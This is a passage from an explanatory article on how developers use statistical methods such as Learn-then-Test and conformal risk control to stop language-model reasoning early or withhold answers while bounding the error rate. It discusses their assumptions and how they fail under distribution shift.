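The developer then tries each threshold on *calibration* questions not used to build the signal. Of the thresholds that pass a statistical test, the developer picks the one that uses the least compute. If none passes, the model reasons in full. Suppose the target is to lose at most 5% of questions, and 200 calibration questions give these invented results.

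| Confidence needed to stop | Questions lost | Reasoning saved | Chance of losing so few if the true risk were 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 8% | 0.04% |
| 97% | 3 | 17% | 0.9% |
| 95% | 4 | 24% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 7 | 33% | 21% |
| 85% | 9 | 39% | 45% |
| 80% | 10 | 44% | 58% |

The 80% threshold lost exactly 5% of the sample, but its true risk could easily be higher. A developer who tries many thresholds and picks the acceptable one that uses the least compute also tends to pick one that did well on these questions partly by chance.

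Under *Learn then Test* (2021), the developer assumes a threshold is unsafe until the results make that implausible. For 95% confidence, the figure in the last column must be no more than 5%. A threshold with four losses passes, but one with five would not, because the chance of five or fewer is 6.2%. So the developer chooses the 95% threshold and saves 24% of the reasoning.

In the version Dong and colleagues use, the developer fixes the order of the thresholds in advance, tests the most cautious first and stops at the first failure. An unsafe threshold can then pass only if the first unsafe one in the list passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however many thresholds the developer tests.

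*Conformal risk control*, from *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), has a more lenient test. The developer adds one imaginary question and counts it as lost. With *k* losses among *n* questions, a threshold passes if

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ target.

With 200 questions and a 5% target, this allows nine losses. The developer can use the 85% threshold and save 39%.

### Confidence and expectation

With Learn-then-Test, at least 95% of the calibration samples a developer might draw lead to a threshold whose true risk is within the target. Conformal risk control limits only the average risk. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, this average covers both the calibration sample and the new question.

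Suppose half of all possible samples lead to a threshold with a true risk of 4%, and the other half to one with 6%. The average is 5%, so conformal risk control with a 5% limit permits this. But a developer whose sample leads to the second threshold has a 6% risk for as long as they use it. Learn-then-Test allows the risk to exceed 5% for at most one sample in twenty.

The stronger guarantee also requires more data. For a 5% target, even a threshold with zero calibration loss needs 59 calibration questions to pass Learn-then-Test at 95% confidence, but only 19 to pass conformal risk control.

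Neither method requires a good signal. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that the guarantee holds regardless of how well the original model fits the data. With a poor signal, only very cautious thresholds pass, so the developer saves little computation.

### Networks that answer from an early layer

Researchers worked on this problem before reasoning models existed. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and an *early-exit network* has extra classifiers along the way that can each give an answer. Later exits are more accurate on average, but they can do worse on some inputs. Jazbec, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity*, tested one of these networks on small photographs. For about a quarter of the photographs,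 the probability it gave to the correct label was at least 50 percentage points lower at some later exit than at an earlier one.

To fix this, they combined the exits by multiplication. In the strictest version, each exit votes for or against every label, and a single vote against a label eliminates it permanently. If the right label is not eliminated, its probability never falls from one exit to the next. But accuracy dropped considerably, because the network had to guess among the remaining labels. A softer version preserved average accuracy and made most of the reversals smaller or rarer.

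A network can also give a *prediction set*, a list of labels meant to include the right one with, say, 95% probability. With standard methods, a label ruled out at one exit can return at the next, so acting on an early list is risky. *Early-Exit Neural Networks with Nested Prediction Sets* (Jazbec, Forré and colleagues, 2023) uses a method designed to keep the right label on every list at once, which lets the network discard labels permanently. The exact calculation requires knowing the right label, so the paper approximates it, which makes the guarantee approximate too. On unfamiliar inputs the list should eventually become empty, which is a useful warning, but it may first become very short, and a user could mistake this for confidence.

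Jazbec, Timans and colleagues then applied risk control to the choice of exit in *Fast yet Safe* (2024). They used 100 calibration images and allowed early exits to raise the error rate by at most 5 percentage points. On average, four networks skipped about 61% of their layers with a guarantee on expected risk, and about 46% with a guarantee that held with 90% confidence. The second guarantee used an *upper confidence bound*, which adds a margin for sampling error to the measured risk. The difference in savings was smaller with 1,000 calibration images.

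### Guarantees for reasoning models

In *Thought calibration*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied Learn-then-Test to reasoning traces. They trained probes to predict whether a model's current answer was correct, or whether it matched the model's eventual answer. On difficult mathematics and science questions similar to the calibration set, their stopping rules cut reasoning by up to 60% with little or no loss of accuracy. On three other benchmarks, the rules cut it by at most 20%.

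The probe for correctness was overconfident and exceeded its risk targets, partly because the model never solves some questions, so even full reasoning may not meet a target for correctness. The probe for consistency kept to its targets better, at least for targets below 10%, though the main test had only 50 questions. It also needs no answer key, because the developer can compare early answers with final ones. But its guarantee limits only how often stopping changes the answer, so it doesn't prevent errors the model would also make with full reasoning.

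Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, added a second threshold for problems the model seems unlikely to solve. The model stops if its confidence is high enough, and gives up if its confidence isn't rising fast enough. They chose thresholds for Qwen3-8B using 50 AIME problems and tested them on the rest, repeating this with 40 random splits. Thresholds that met the target risk on the calibration problems often exceeded it on the others. When they chose thresholds using an upper confidence bound on the risk, the risk stayed below the target.

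Giving up saved little reasoning when three-quarters of the problems were solvable. It saved much more when at least half were unsolvable, because the model often never became confident on unsolvable problems and, without the option to give up, reasoned to its limit.

Wang and colleagues define the loss for giving up as the share of the current and remaining steps at which the model would have had the right answer. If there are 100 such steps and the model would have the right answer only at the last one, giving up counts as a loss of only 0.01, even though the user misses a right answer. With a 5% limit on this loss, the model could therefore give up on many more than 5% of questions when full reasoning would have solved them.

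### Does a clever rule beat a fixed budget?

Developers usually compare a stopping rule with full reasoning, but Dong and colleagues compared theirs with a simpler rule that cuts every trace at the same length. Their learned rule combines eight features, including the model's confidence, how long its answer has stayed the same, and how often it writes words such as "wait". They used Learn-then-Test to choose both the learned rule's threshold and the fixed length, for a 5% target at 95% confidence. The table gives the average results for Qwen3-32B.

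| Questions | Saved by fixed length | Saved by learned rule | Questions lost (fixed, learned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 33.6% | 50.6% | 3.4%, 3.4% |
| Competition mathematics | 18.3% | 28.7% | 2.2%, 2.6% |
| Mixed academic subjects | 33.4% | 19.2% | 3.3%, 3.1% |
| Graduate-level science | 4.7% | 19.2% | 1.0%, 1.8% |

Stopping at a fixed length did well on mixed academic subjects largely because the model got 18% of those questions wrong even after full reasoning. Stopping early on those wrong answers loses no correct ones, and a fixed limit cuts off all the long reasoning that leads to them. On graduate-level science, the model reached some right answers very late, so the limit had to be long for every question.

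Across 15 combinations of model and task, the fixed length saved 20.5% on average and the learned rule saved 22.7%. Rules based on a single signal, such as confidence, usually did worse than a fixed length. Such signals are sometimes high for a wrong answer, so only a very cautious threshold can meet a 5% target.

The learned rule also requires repeated provisional answers. If a service charges for rereading the trace each time, even at a few percent of the price of writing it, the rule's advantage in mathematics disappears. Developers can test both approaches on their own questions and use the cheaper one that passes. This saved 23.7% on average when rereading was free.

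### Withholding an answer

A model that runs out of time can also decline to answer. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) separates learning to solve problems from deciding which answers to submit. Its method, Tail-CRC, first trains a model to solve as many problems as possible within a token limit. It then scores each answer by how improbable its least likely 10% of tokens were under the model, and withholds the answer if the score is too high.

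Conformal risk control sets the cutoff. With 300 calibration problems and a 6.5% target for wrong submissions, at most 18 wrong answers may pass the cutoff, since (18 + 1)/301 is 6.3% and (19 + 1)/301 is 6.6%. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on two sets of mathematics problems, as shares of all problems.

| Problems and token limit | Right and wrong if it submits everything | Right and wrong with the cutoff | Right answers given up per wrong one avoided |
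|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, 4,000 | 41.4%, 18.9% | 33.9%, 7.1% | 0.64 |
| DAPO, 8,000 | 57.5%, 26.4% | 39.1%, 5.9% | 0.90 |
| Omni-MATH, 4,000 | 29.3%, 30.3% | 16.7%, 5.8% | 0.51 |
| Omni-MATH, 8,000 | 38.8%, 41.8% | 18.0%, 6.5% | 0.59 |

The last column also gives the break-even point. If a withheld answer is worth nothing, the cutoff in the third row is worthwhile when a wrong answer does more than 0.51 times as much harm as a right one does good. The break-even point depends on how safe it is to do nothing, as with the doctor who may leave both diseases untreated. Withholding also saves no computation, because the model has already written the answer, whereas Wang and colleagues' model gives up earlier.

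The 7.1% in the first row exceeds the target, which is possible because the guarantee is on expected risk. Chen and Li met their targets in 28 of 36 tests. When they repeatedly redrew the calibration and test problems for the 4,000-token limit, the average was 6.4% on DAPO and 6.3% on Omni-MATH.

The target also covers all problems, not just those the model answers. In the third row, the model submits answers to only 22.5% of problems, and about a quarter of those answers are wrong. Chen and Li also tried using Learn-then-Test to limit the share of submitted answers that are wrong. On Omni-MATH, only 3 of 72 attempts produced a cutoff that passed, all three at a lenient 30% limit.

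Training a model to be cautious is an alternative, but Chen and Li found that it interferes with learning. The penalty for a wrong answer equaled the reward for a right one, so submitting nothing was the better choice on any problem the model got right less than half the time. On DAPO with the 4,000-token limit, this penalty lowered wrong answers from 18.9% to 10.2%, but it also lowered right answers from 41.4% to 29.4%, and the model ran out of tokens more often.

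### An average over many questions

Like a performance profile, a statistical guarantee applies to a group of questions, not to any particular one. Suppose a reasoner calls an integer from 2,401 to 2,500 prime if none of the first nine primes divides it. It will be wrong about five of the 100 integers, which exactly meets a 5% error target. But someone who asks about 2,491, one of those five, will be told it is prime and will have no way to tell that answer from a correct one.

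Errors can also be concentrated in one type of question. If 90% of questions are easy and a rule loses 1% of them, it can lose 41% of the hard ones and still lose only 5% overall. A user who asks only hard questions would find the rule unreliable.

### When more caution does harm

The standard proof for conformal risk control assumes that a more cautious threshold never increases the loss on any question. Tail-CRC meets this assumption because a stricter cutoff only withholds more answers, but stopping rules don't always meet it, since further reasoning sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one, as Nguyen and colleagues' audit found. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that, without this assumption, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum.

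The proof in *Fast yet Safe* assumes only that the average loss never rises with more computation, which seems too weak. Suppose each of 100 thresholds has a true risk of 6%, with losses independent across thresholds, and the target is 5%. A threshold passes if it has nine or fewer losses on 200 calibration questions, and each has about a 23% chance of that. The developer will almost certainly find one that passes, but its true risk will still be 6%. Real thresholds mostly lose the same questions, so the problem should usually be much smaller, and the networks in that paper did meet their targets. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) traces the guarantee to stability instead, which roughly means that one calibration question has little effect on the choice of threshold.

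*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes one way to restore the guarantee, though it saves fewer tokens. It assigns each threshold the worst loss at that threshold or any more cautious one. If a model is right after 500 tokens, wrong after 1,000 and right again after 2,000, a 500-token limit counts as wrong on that question. Learn-then-Test doesn't assume monotone losses, but if risk rises and falls along the list of thresholds, the developer may stop testing before reaching a safe one that uses fewer tokens.

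### When the questions change

All these guarantees assume that new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. Dong and colleagues tested what happens otherwise by choosing a rule on one benchmark and using it on another. Both the fixed length and the learned rule exceeded the 5% target in 18 of 44 pairs of benchmarks, and in the worst case the fixed length lost 50.8% of questions.

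Most failures came from applying a stopping rule to questions that need longer reasoning than those it was chosen for. With Qwen3-8B, a fixed length chosen for school arithmetic lost 22.6% of competition problems. Applying a rule to questions that need less reasoning was usually safe but wasteful. The learned rule adapts to each question but was hardly more robust than the fixed length.

Tail-CRC's cutoffs had the same weakness. With cutoffs chosen on DAPO, a smaller model submitted every answer it completed on Omni-MATH and gave wrong answers to up to 12.8% of problems. *Conformal Thinking* reports better results for thresholds set with an upper confidence bound, which stayed within their targets when moved between mathematics and science questions. However, the threshold for giving up worked less well when the new problems needed longer reasoning.

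Choosing the threshold again on the new questions brought the average risk back under the target in all 44 of Dong and colleagues' pairs. Noticing that the threshold needs to change is harder, because once a rule is in use, nobody sees the answers the model would have given with more time. To check, the developer has to let the model finish on a sample of new questions with known answers and count how many correct answers the rule would have lost.
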